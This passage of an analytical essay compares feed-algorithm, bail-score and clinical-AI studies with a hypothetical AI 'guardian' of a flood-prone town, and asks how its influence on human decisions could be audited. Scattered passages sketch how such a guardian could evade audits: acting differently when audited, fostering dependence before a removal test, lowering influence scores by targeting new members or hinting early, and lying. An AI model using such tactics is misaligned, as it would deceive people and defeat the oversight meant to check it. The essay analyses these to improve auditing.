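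Bagchi and colleagues also warned that a company could improve its algorithm while researchers were studying it and change it back afterwards. A guardian that knew when it would be audited could do the same.

### Switching on and off at X

The Meta trial took the algorithm away from people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching an algorithm off and switching one on. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov. Before the experiment, 76 percent used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one.

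The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. Afterwards, 4,965 people completed a second survey. Among the 1,206 who had started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who had to switch the algorithm on with those who left it off. Among the other 3,759, who had started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who had to switch the algorithm off with those who kept it on.

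The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Positive numbers in the political rows mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin position. The interval shows the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | 95 percent interval | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | 0.03 to 0.25 | −0.055 |
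| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0.007 |
| All political attitudes combined | 0.124 | 0.04 to 0.21 | 0.017 |

An effect of 0.12 would move a user in the middle of the range past about 5 percent of the others. The researchers told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*) that such effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks, while many people have used algorithmic feeds for years.

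Switching off the algorithm had no statistically significant effects. For all political attitudes combined, the published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal would have been about −0.12, well outside that range, so a small sample alone doesn't explain the lack of a significant effect.

Attitudes to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, show the pattern. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 33.4 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as anti-Zelensky, compared with 40.9 percent of those who switched the algorithm on. After seven weeks, the figure was almost the same for long-term users who switched the algorithm off (40.2 percent) as for those who kept it on (41.0 percent).

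Neither switch measurably changed which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party, or how satisfied they were with life. But a feed can change how much people dislike the other party. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a 2024 experiment that filtered hostile political posts out of the feeds of 1,256 X users and changed their feelings towards the other side. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that the shift, two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", was roughly equal to three years of natural change. An algorithm may therefore have no detectable effect on an attitude that a different algorithm could change.

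### Why the change lasted

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasted because the algorithm changed whom people followed. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were about 3 percent more likely. Posts by political activists were 27 percent more likely to appear, while posts by news organizations were 58 percent less likely.

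Some people then chose to follow the activists they had discovered. Among the 2,387 participants who let the researchers see which accounts they followed, switching the algorithm on increased the following of conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.32). Switching it off had no significant effect. Someone who goes back to the chronological feed still gets posts from every account they started following while the algorithm was on.

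To isolate this effect, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds that people would have seen after the experiment. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of people who had never switched (interval 2.6 to 15.5). The algorithm doesn't rank a chronological feed, so the difference must have come from changes in whom people followed. This difference did not exist before the experiment.

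This is good evidence that the algorithm changes later feeds. It is weaker evidence that the followed accounts kept opinions from changing back, because the researchers didn't randomly assign some people to unfollow them. The researchers suggest that the same process could explain the Meta result. It would also fit older experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether and so lost both the algorithm and the accounts they followed. Stopping reduced political polarization in 2018 and reported support for Trump in 2020, though the 2020 result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

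In the X experiment, people who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news than people who started on the default. The contrast between switching on and switching off remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Someone who had deliberately avoided the algorithm might respond to it more strongly than someone who had never thought about it.

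Outside experts were mostly positive about the study. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Quattrociocchi called it one of the most rigorous independent experiments on feeds, but thought the algorithm worked by promoting engaging posts, which happened to be conservative, rather than by direct ideological persuasion. This fits with *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which found that Twitter's ranking favoured angry and partisan posts compared with a chronological baseline.

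The journalism professor Ramón Salaverría cautioned that seven weeks can't show what years of exposure do. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán added that the study covers only people who already use X often, and that X keeps changing its algorithm, so the results could be different today. A newer study gives some sign of this. In 2023, the effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, but in the newer study, which Bonk (2026) reported in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Democrats were the most affected group. The direction of the 2023 effect probably doesn't predict the direction in other years or on other platforms. The asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off may be more general, but researchers have yet to test both changes on another large platform.

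### Twitter's one percent

Most of the X users who started on the chronological feed had presumably seen the algorithmic feed before, because it was the default, so the experiment switched the algorithm back on for them. A better comparison would use people who had never had the algorithmic feed, and Twitter kept such a group.

When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it excluded a random 1 percent of its users worldwide. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of 4 percent of users who had the ranking. They asked how much more likely people were to see a set of tweets on the ranked feed:

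$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of ranked users who saw them}}{\text{share of chronological users who saw them}} - 1$$

In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, for example, it amplified Conservative legislators' tweets by 167 percent and Liberals' by 43 percent. These figures describe what people saw but don't show whether anyone's opinions changed.

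The 1 percent never had a ranked feed, but they still used a network shaped by ranking. The people they followed had ranked feeds and passed on what they found there. Politicians and journalists could also learn which tweets did well and write more like them. The trial therefore violates SUTVA, as Huszár and colleagues acknowledge. They expect this to make the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the algorithm's effect. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve the ranking, so the control group influenced the algorithm whose effect it was used to measure.

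A contaminated control group can also make an algorithm look better than it is. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (squidgetx, 2023), a former employee of an unnamed social media company recalls an internal report in defense of ranking. The company had switched ranking off for a small group of users for a few weeks, and they spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more posts. But years of ranking had allowed people to publish huge amounts of mediocre content, because the algorithm would hide most of it. Users without ranking had to scroll through all of it. The writer argues that much of that content probably wouldn't have been there if ranking had never existed. The post is an anonymous recollection with no figures, but its reasoning doesn't depend on them.

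Comparing users with people who have never joined a platform doesn't solve the problem either. Theo Serlin, a political economist, told Straight Arrow News (*Social media like X changes your politics*) that people who used Twitter before Elon Musk bought it became more conservative relative to people who didn't. But journalists and politicians carry arguments from X into newspapers and parliament, as the philosopher Belén Laspra noted in her comments on the 2023 experiment, so people without an account may still be reading what the algorithm promoted.

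### The levee after the guardian leaves

The levee figures have the same asymmetry as the X experiment. Learning of the guardian lowers the probability of a levee from 0.90 to 0.40, but switching the guardian off after twenty years raises it only to 0.55. Auditors who assumed that switching the guardian off undoes all its effects would miss more than two thirds of its influence.

If the town had completely forgotten how to build levees, the probability might stay at 0.40 after the guardian left, and the auditors would find no influence. A guardian could therefore hide its influence by making the town as dependent as possible and then agreeing to a removal test.

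A short test would be even more misleading. Participants in the X experiment knew they could have their old feed back after seven weeks. A council that expected its guardian back in seven weeks would have little reason to start building a levee that takes years to finish, whereas the figure of 0.55 applies to a guardian that has been permanently removed.

Keeping one town without a guardian from the beginning, like Twitter's 1 percent, would avoid the problem of lasting effects but not the problem of contamination. Suppose every other town in the country has a guardian. The engineering schools have closed for lack of students, and people in the control town half expect a neighbour's guardian to come if the river rises. Say this town builds a levee with probability 0.80, another invented figure. Write $P(z, g)$ for the probability of a levee, where *z* is 1 if the town has a guardian and *g*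 is 1 if all the others do. Then

$$\underbrace{P(1,1) - P(0,0)}_{-0.50} = \underbrace{P(1,1) - P(0,1)}_{-0.40} + \underbrace{P(0,1) - P(0,0)}_{-0.10}$$

Comparing the control town with the others gives −0.40. The remaining −0.10 affects towns with and without a guardian alike, so it cancels out of the comparison, however many control towns are added. Randomizing whole regions would help if the regions had little effect on each other, but not if the guardian prevents wars and plagues everywhere, because no region would then be outside its influence.

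### How far a feed resembles a guardian

A feed algorithm and a guardian would both be part of everyday life for people who never chose to have them. Other people would adapt too, so someone who opted out would still live among people who hadn't. The operator of either system could also change it without telling the people measuring it.

A feed algorithm is active every time someone opens the app, whereas the levee guardian has lowered the probability of a levee without doing anything to the river. The feed experiments therefore provide evidence about lasting effects and contaminated control groups, but very little about how readers respond to a power that isn't used. The closest thing to an anticipated reaction occurs among people who write posts that they expect the algorithm to promote.

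The effect sizes don't carry over either, because a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in survey answers can't be converted into a probability that a council builds a levee. The effects also differ in how long they last. A user can unfollow an activist in a few seconds, but a town that has lost its engineers may need many years to train new ones. A town without its guardian may also have no substitute for it, whereas Facebook's users could spend more time on Instagram.

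A control group would also be riskier for towns than for feed users. Few people would object to being randomly assigned a chronological feed, but a town randomly assigned to have no guardian could lose residents in the next flood. Recording how towns vote before any guardian arrives would be safer. Those records would be the best evidence for the 0.90, although they would become less relevant as the river, the town and the price of levees changed.

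## AI advice for judges and doctors

A guardian's advice should be easier to test than its protection, because leaving a council without an answer for one vote is much less risky than leaving a town without a rescuer. Judges and doctors already use AI systems that only advise them. Researchers can measure the influence of such advice by showing it in randomly chosen cases and comparing the decisions made with and without it. They can also ask people for a decision, show them the advice and let them change their minds. In both designs, all participants already know that the adviser exists.

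### A risk score in randomly chosen cases

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to produce risk scores for missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with local considerations to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond.

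*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in which the same judge received the score in a random half of cases and decided the rest without it. The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, only about 40 percent of those in the trial, so the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in their 2024 preprint.

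| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge demanded cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge demanded cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge demanded cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Showing judges the score raised their agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between about 2 and 10 points. But the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, because judges demanded bail more often when the score favoured it and less often when it didn't, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. An auditor who looked only at how often judges demanded bail would have found almost no influence. To detect this kind of influence, auditors need to know what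 the advice was, not just whether judges received it.

Measuring whether the judge's decisions improved is harder. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way around this. Consider the people who would not have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond. Let $p_{01}$ be the share of all cases in which the judge demands bail from such a person, which is an error, and $p_{00}$ the share in which the judge releases one. The two shares add up to the proportion of such people among all those arrested. Because the researchers assigned the score at random, this proportion should be the same with and without the score. Therefore

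$$p_{01}(\text{shown}) - p_{01}(\text{withheld}) = p_{00}(\text{withheld}) - p_{00}(\text{shown})$$

The right-hand side involves only people the judge released, whose behaviour could be observed. The researchers could therefore estimate how much the score changed the rate of unnecessary bail without knowing the rate itself.

They found no significant change in unnecessary bail, in releases followed by a new crime, or in the total of the two. Always following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions did. The score influenced the judge without measurably improving the decisions. Under a non-interference clause, that influence would count whether or not it improved decisions, but a town would have less reason to tolerate it if it didn't.

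The trial assumes that showing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first-arrest cases to make this assumption more credible, and they cite earlier evidence consistent with it. But a judge who has seen hundreds of scores may have learned which facts raise them, and could use that knowledge when no score is shown. Decisions in the two groups of cases would then be more alike, and the trial would understate the score's influence.

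The same could happen to the levee council. If the guardian answered in randomly chosen votes and the council learned nothing from other answers, the trial would measure an influence of 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. But suppose answers about bridges and dams had already taught the councillors to think about flooded shops, raising their probability of voting for the levee without an answer from 0.40 to 0.50. The trial would then measure only +0.10, because some of the guardian's influence had reached the comparison group. A guardian could exploit this by teaching general rules whenever it was allowed to advise. Once the council reasoned exactly as the guardian did, an answer would change nothing and the measured influence would be zero.

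The design also requires that people under arrest don't know whether the judge saw the score, so that the score can affect their later behaviour only through the judge's decision. A guardian's answer would be hard to keep from the town. Residents who heard it might move their belongings upstairs whether or not the council built a levee, and the trial would mix the effect of these moves with the effect of the vote.

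### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) used the decide-first design, in which a doctor makes a diagnosis, sees the AI's diagnosis and then gives a final answer. Many earlier studies recorded only how often the final answer matched the AI's, which doesn't show whether the doctor followed the advice or already agreed with it. Recording the first answer also exposes an AI that, like Dahl's chameleon, predicts what the doctor will say and recommends that. The doctor then always agrees with the AI, but no answer changes.

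One of their metrics, the influence index, measures how much closer the doctor's answers move to the AI's. It corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\text{index} = A_{\text{final}} - A_{\text{first}}, \qquad A = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose a doctor and an AI each read 100 scans and each report a lesion in half of them, so they would agree on about half by chance. The doctor's first answers match the AI's on 70 scans, which gives $A = (0.70 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40$. After seeing the advice, the doctor switches to the AI's answer on 16 scans and away from it on 2, and still reports a lesion in half the scans. The final answers match on 84 scans, so $A$ rises to 0.68 and the index is $0.68 - 0.40 = 0.28$.

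A related metric, deference strength, is the share of all recommendations that lead someone to switch to the AI's answer, here 0.16. Unlike the index, it does not count switches away from the AI's answer. Neither metric depends on whether the advice was right.

Campagner and colleagues applied their metrics to four medical studies. They report 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, but the participants they list for the individual studies add up to 314. The last column shows the odds of a correct answer after the advice divided by the odds before it, so a value above 1 means that the final answers were more accurate than the first ones.

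| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement with the AI | Deference strength | Influence index | Change in the odds of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.21 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| Knee scans (MRI) | 12 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.06 |

The X-ray and MRI studies have almost the same final agreement, but one has the highest influence index and the other has the lowest. Endoscopists agreed with the AI most often, but only 7 percent of its recommendations led them to switch to its answer. These contrasts are a good reason to record the first decision.

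The rankings are much less certain. In the X-ray study, seven orthopaedists looked at 12 images each, so the index is based on 84 decisions. The MRI study's overall index of zero is hard to reconcile with its results for smaller groups. When Campagner and colleagues divided the radiologists by expertise, confidence or skill, and by whether the advice came with an explanation, every group had a positive index, from 0.03 to 0.18. The overall zero is therefore poor evidence that the advice had no influence.

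Averages also hide large differences between people. In the ECG study, novices who received advice without an explanation changed about a quarter of their answers, always to match the AI, while experts changed fewer than a tenth. A guardian that wanted to sway a council while keeping its average influence score low could focus on the newest members.

The decide-first design has no comparison group of doctors who look twice without advice. In the endoscopy study, participants watched each video once, answered, and then watched it again with arrows and circles marking suspected lesions. On the second viewing, some may have spotted a lesion that they would have found without the markings. The metrics include all such changes in the AI's measured influence. A study could separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look by showing some participants the same video again without the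 markings.

Asking for a first answer can also affect how people decide. Doctors may defend their first answer, which would make the advice look less influential than it is in ordinary use. But doctors who know that advice is coming may think less hard beforehand, which would make their first answers worse and the advice appear to help more than it does. All four studies asked for a first answer, so they can't show how large either effect is.

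A decide-first study of the levee council would have the same problem. It would measure the +0.20 for the guardian's answer but miss the −0.50, because the council knew about the guardian before the first vote. Campagner and colleagues define influence as an effect the system has "through its output", so the −0.50 would not count as influence under their definition.

A guardian could also manipulate the first vote. If it hinted at its answer a week before the council met, the first and final votes would both reflect the hint, and the index would fall. Auditors would have to record the first decision before the council had any contact with the guardian, which is impossible if the guardian is always present.

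### Advice that nobody asks for

The −0.50 combines the effects of knowing about the guardian and being able to consult it. To separate them, suppose the guardian announces that it will still rescue everyone but will answer no questions. The council hires a hydrologist instead, whose report reminds it of the shops and cellars. Suppose it then votes to build with probability 0.50.

| Situation | Probability of a levee | Change from the row above |
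|---|---|---|
| The guardian never existed | 0.90 | |
| It will rescue people but answers no questions | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| It can answer questions, but the council hears no answer | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| It answers the question about flood risk | 0.60 | +0.20 |

The −0.10 is the availability effect. The whole advice service raises the probability by only 0.10 compared with a council that can't ask, which is half the 0.20 that either design would measure for the answer. The other 0.10 makes up for research that the council would have done if it couldn't ask.

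Experiments on memory come closest to testing this effect alone. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner asked people to type trivia statements into a computer. Some believed the computer would save what they typed, and others believed it would erase it. Those who expected it to be erased remembered more, although neither group could look anything up during the memory test. If the result is right, expecting to have access was enough to change how much people learned.

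Later attempts to repeat this research had mixed results. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues tried to replicate 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including one from the 2011 paper. That experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, by measuring how quickly they named the colours of computer-related words. The replication failed, which weakened the paper's broader claim that people automatically think of computers when they lack an answer, though it didn't test the saving effect directly. In 2021, Schooler and Storm found that people remembered saved information less well when they thought the saving process was reliable.

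That condition makes the effect more plausible, because people have little reason to rely on a computer that loses files. Similarly, the council's interest in the levee depends on how much it trusts the guardian to get everyone out. But forgetting trivia does almost no harm, whereas a council that neglects the river may lose its harvest. The memory experiments are therefore better evidence that availability effects exist than of how large they are.

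### Doctors after AI

The AI's availability may matter more in skilled work, where people have to stay alert and keep practising. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

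In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 percent) in the three months before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) in the three months after. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

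The 19 doctors were experienced, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the study compared two short periods without random assignment, so the patients may have differed between them, or the rate may have been falling anyway. Once AI was available, doctors may also have used it for particular kinds of patients, which would have changed the mix of patients in the unassisted procedures. The review's search found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill, and the review treats this one as an early signal.

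A newer Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. As a substitute for the adenoma rate, the researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

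| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the gap almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. The experienced doctors' rate didn't change significantly at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

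This trial had no comparison group either, and every doctor went through the stages in the same order. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last stage. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure, for adenomas, was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap. The Norwegian trial makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate seem less likely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

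Whether the AI was still available might also explain part of the difference. The Polish doctors worked without AI in some procedures while their centres used it routinely in others. The Norwegian doctors knew that the AI was gone. If doctors pay less attention while AI is generally available but recover when they have to work without it, we would expect a fall in Poland and no lasting fall in Norway. The studies differ in too many other ways to test this, but a trial could test it by removing the AI from some centres and switching it off only for randomly chosen procedures in others.

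A decline in unassisted work also makes a randomized trial of AI advice misleading. Suppose a hospital with the Polish figures starts a trial after its doctors have adapted to AI. Doctors without AI find adenomas in 22.4 percent of procedures. If doctors with AI found them in 28.4 percent, the trial would show a benefit of 6.0 points, but patients would be no better off, because the rate was also 28.4 percent before the hospital bought the system. The trial would still help the hospital decide whether to switch the AI off, since the detection rate would fall by 6.0 points at first, but it would be a poor guide to whether the hospital should have bought it.

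Comparison groups that have never used AI are also becoming scarce. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), about one in seven people in the world. The rest probably differ from users in age, income and country, and some use other companies' systems. A researcher who withholds AI advice from a group of doctors today may have a contaminated control group, like Twitter's users without ranking, if it includes doctors who asked a chatbot about another patient that morning.

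## What the person would decide on reflection

Trials of AI advice need a comparison group of people who haven't had the advice, and such people are getting harder to find. The reflective counterfactual, which is what people would decide with full information and time to think, can serve as the baseline instead. Influence counts as help if it moves a decision towards this considered judgement (0.75 for the levee council), and as interference only if it moves the decision away.

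Philosophers developed this idea for other purposes, mainly to say what is good for a person or when a desire is really that person's own. Their versions differ enough that the same guardian could pass under one and fail under another.

### An adviser, a history and an extrapolation

In 1952, Roderick Firth explained moral judgements through an imaginary ideal observer who knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. On his account, calling an act right means that any such observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer could be anyone, so we can learn little from this account about what a particular council would decide.

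Peter Railton replaced the observer with an improved version of the person. *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of his essays, quotes the thought experiment. A+ is an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and all the facts, including complete knowledge of himself. We ask A+ what he would want A to want, which may differ from what he wants for himself. If A is the councillor, A+ would not need a hydrologist's report, because he would already know its contents, but he would want A to order one.

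According to *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), such theories are appealing because they make a person's good depend on something in that person. If our good had nothing to do with what moves us, it would be hard to see why we should care about it. But people can be wrong about their own good. According to Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025), Railton takes a person's interests to consist of natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. On that view, the 0.75 is a fact about the council that both the councillors and the guardian could get wrong.

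John Christman judged whether a desire is a person's own by how it arose, not by what an adviser would say about it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions Christman (1991) set in *Autonomy and Personal History*. They require that the person did not resist the way the desire developed, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. This lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. The reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

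Suppose the guardian falsely tells the council that a levee will attract tourists, and the probability of building rises to 0.75, which is what it would be if the council decided on reflection. An auditor who compared the vote with the advice of fully informed councillors would find nothing wrong. The guardian still fails Christman's test, because councillors who noticed the lie would have resisted it. An honest but incomplete answer that leaves the probability at 0.60 passes the test, although the probability is 0.15 lower than it would be on reflection.

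Christman didn't require people to form their desires in any particular way to be autonomous. He thought that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, one could imagine someone who autonomously wanted to make choices that way. So a town could ask the guardian to persuade it, much as the drinker gave a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet, and the resulting opinions would still be the town's own.

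*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes extrapolating what humanity as a whole would want. Yudkowsky meant this as the first task for a superintelligent AI, which might then replace itself with whatever people turned out to want. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts. Humanity's volition is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together.

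The last condition matters for a council. People ordinarily change their minds by talking to one another, so Yudkowsky didn't want to extrapolate the person you would become alone in a padded cell. He also wanted to consider how strong and clear a wish was, not just how many people held it. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. If a few shopkeepers by the river strongly want the levee and everyone else is mildly against the expense, his method and a vote of well-informed councillors could give different results.

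### Help without a control town

With the reflective baseline, unlike the inaction baseline, we can distinguish a useful answer from a harmful one. The table uses the levee figures and the frightening speech from the example of the guardian that wanted to spare its boats.

| What the guardian does | Probability of a levee | Distance from 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps silent | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Answers the question | 0.60 | 0.15 |
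| Gives a frightening speech | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The guardian may give the answer because it brings the council closer to its own considered judgement. Deciding this doesn't require finding a town that never had a guardian or switching one off for twenty years, and it doesn't depend on whether the guardian meant to change the vote.

But the speech also leaves the council closer to 0.75 than silence does. A rule allowing anything that reduced the distance would let the guardian frighten people. A rule requiring the smallest possible distance would be worse, because it would put the guardian in charge of the town's education until the figure reached 0.75.

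It would be safer to use the considered judgement to limit what the guardian may do than to give the guardian a duty to bring that judgement about. The guardian could then influence a vote only if doing so moved the result closer to 0.75 and the councillors wouldn't have resisted the method. Yudkowsky wanted a similar asymmetry, in which his AI would need much less agreement among people's extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. If our distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might be a reason to stop people destroying all the cheesecakes, but not to make anyone eat more.

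### Better off, as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used a less demanding standard in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice, such as a reminder or a default option, that steers people but leaves them free to choose. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

The economist Robert Sugden objected that they switched between two meanings of this phrase. The first covers people who know they lack self-control and want help, which he thought was a narrow range of cases. The second refers to latent preferences, the stable wishes people would act on if they made no mistakes. Under the second meaning, a planner who nudges people is acting on a theory about what they really want, which Sugden called straightforwardly paternalistic.

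Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied that many cases are easy. In one of his examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so he is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. In another, Ted wants to stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packet help him. Sunstein also didn't mind the charge of paternalism, because a satellite navigation device is paternalistic about the route but still lets the driver choose the destination.

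Sunstein agreed that other cases are harder. Thomas doesn't know whether to have a risky operation. If his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, he has the operation and is content. If the doctor stresses what he could lose by accepting, he refuses and is equally content. Either piece of advice makes Thomas better off as judged by himself. Sunstein concluded that planners would have to study people's welfare directly, or find out what informed people typically choose when they have to make an active choice. The standard would still exclude advice that Thomas was unhappy with afterwards.

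In his rejoinder, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) doubts that Thomas would stay content. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that stressed the risks and wish he had refused. His judgement depends on how the facts are presented, so the doctor can't use it to decide how to present them. Sunstein would need Thomas to have an underlying preference that doesn't depend on presentation, and Sugden thinks psychology gives us no reason to believe in one.

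Sunstein and Sugden also disagreed about how many people want help with self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70 percent said they had a self-control issue, large or small. Sugden complained that the question began by telling them that many people have such issues, which is itself a nudge. He preferred to look at how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. The two figures are compatible, since many people admit to a weakness without wanting anyone to restrain them. The lower figure seems more relevant to a guardian, because those gamblers asked to be restrained.

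The levee council resembles Luke if it already cares about the shops but has stopped thinking about them, in which case the guardian's answer is a reminder. If the councillors have no settled view, they are more like Thomas, and there may be no considered judgement of 0.75 to discover. Auditors could test this by having different people present the same facts to similar councils in different ways. If the votes depended heavily on the presentation, the auditors should be wary of any single figure.

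### A changed world or a displaced judgement

Some of the fall from 0.90 to 0.40 is a sensible response to a changed world, because a levee is worth less once nobody will drown. The rest comes from councillors who no longer think about the river at all, because they rely on the guardian instead of their own judgement.

To separate the two, we need to know what an equally careful council would decide in a town that never had a guardian. Suppose that council would build with probability 0.95.

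| | As the council actually decides | After full reflection |
|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| A known, silent guardian | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The total fall then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.40 - 0.90}_{-0.50} = \underbrace{0.75 - 0.95}_{-0.20} + \underbrace{(0.40 - 0.75) - (0.90 - 0.95)}_{-0.30}$$

The −0.20 is the change a careful council would make because nobody will drown. The −0.30 is the harm to the council's judgement. Without a guardian, the council falls 0.05 short of what it would decide on reflection, and with a silent guardian it falls 0.35 short. Baselines that compare only actual votes can't separate these two effects.

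Calculating the split still requires imagining a world without a guardian. Auditors who want only a standard for today's vote must decide whether the reflecting council lives with a guardian. If it doesn't, the standard is 0.95, and the guardian's answer leaves the real council 0.35 below it. The guardian could then justify pressing the town to pay for protection against drownings that won't happen. It seems better to let the reflecting council know about the guardian, because a careful person would want to know about it.

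This choice lets the guardian change the standard. Suppose that after twenty years the engineers have retired and a levee costs twice as much. A careful council would take the price into account and might now build with probability only 0.50. If the actual probability is still 0.40, the gap between what the council does and what it would do on reflection is only 0.10. The guardian's score has improved because the town has lost the expertise to build, and the measure now treats that loss as part of the council's circumstances, although it began with the guardian displacing the council's judgement.

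Auditors could prevent this by imagining a reflecting council that has the guardian's rescues but also the engineers it would have kept if it had planned carefully from the start. They would then have to reconstruct twenty years of history, which this baseline was meant to avoid. Still, imagining a more careful town with the same guardian is easier than imagining a world where nobody ever built one.

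A guardian that acts on the reflecting council's judgement can also determine that judgement. Suppose it keeps its boats in the town only if a careful council wouldn't build the levee. Let the chance of a serious flood be 0.01, the weight of the lives 1,000, the damage to the shops 100 and the cost of the levee 5. If the boats are elsewhere, the levee is worth 0.01 × 1,100 = 11, so a careful council builds it and the boats can stay away. If the boats are in the town, they would save the lives, so the levee is worth only 0.01 × 100 = 1. The council then doesn't build it, and the boats have to stay. Both outcomes are consistent with the guardian's rule, so it can choose between them by deciding where to send its boats.

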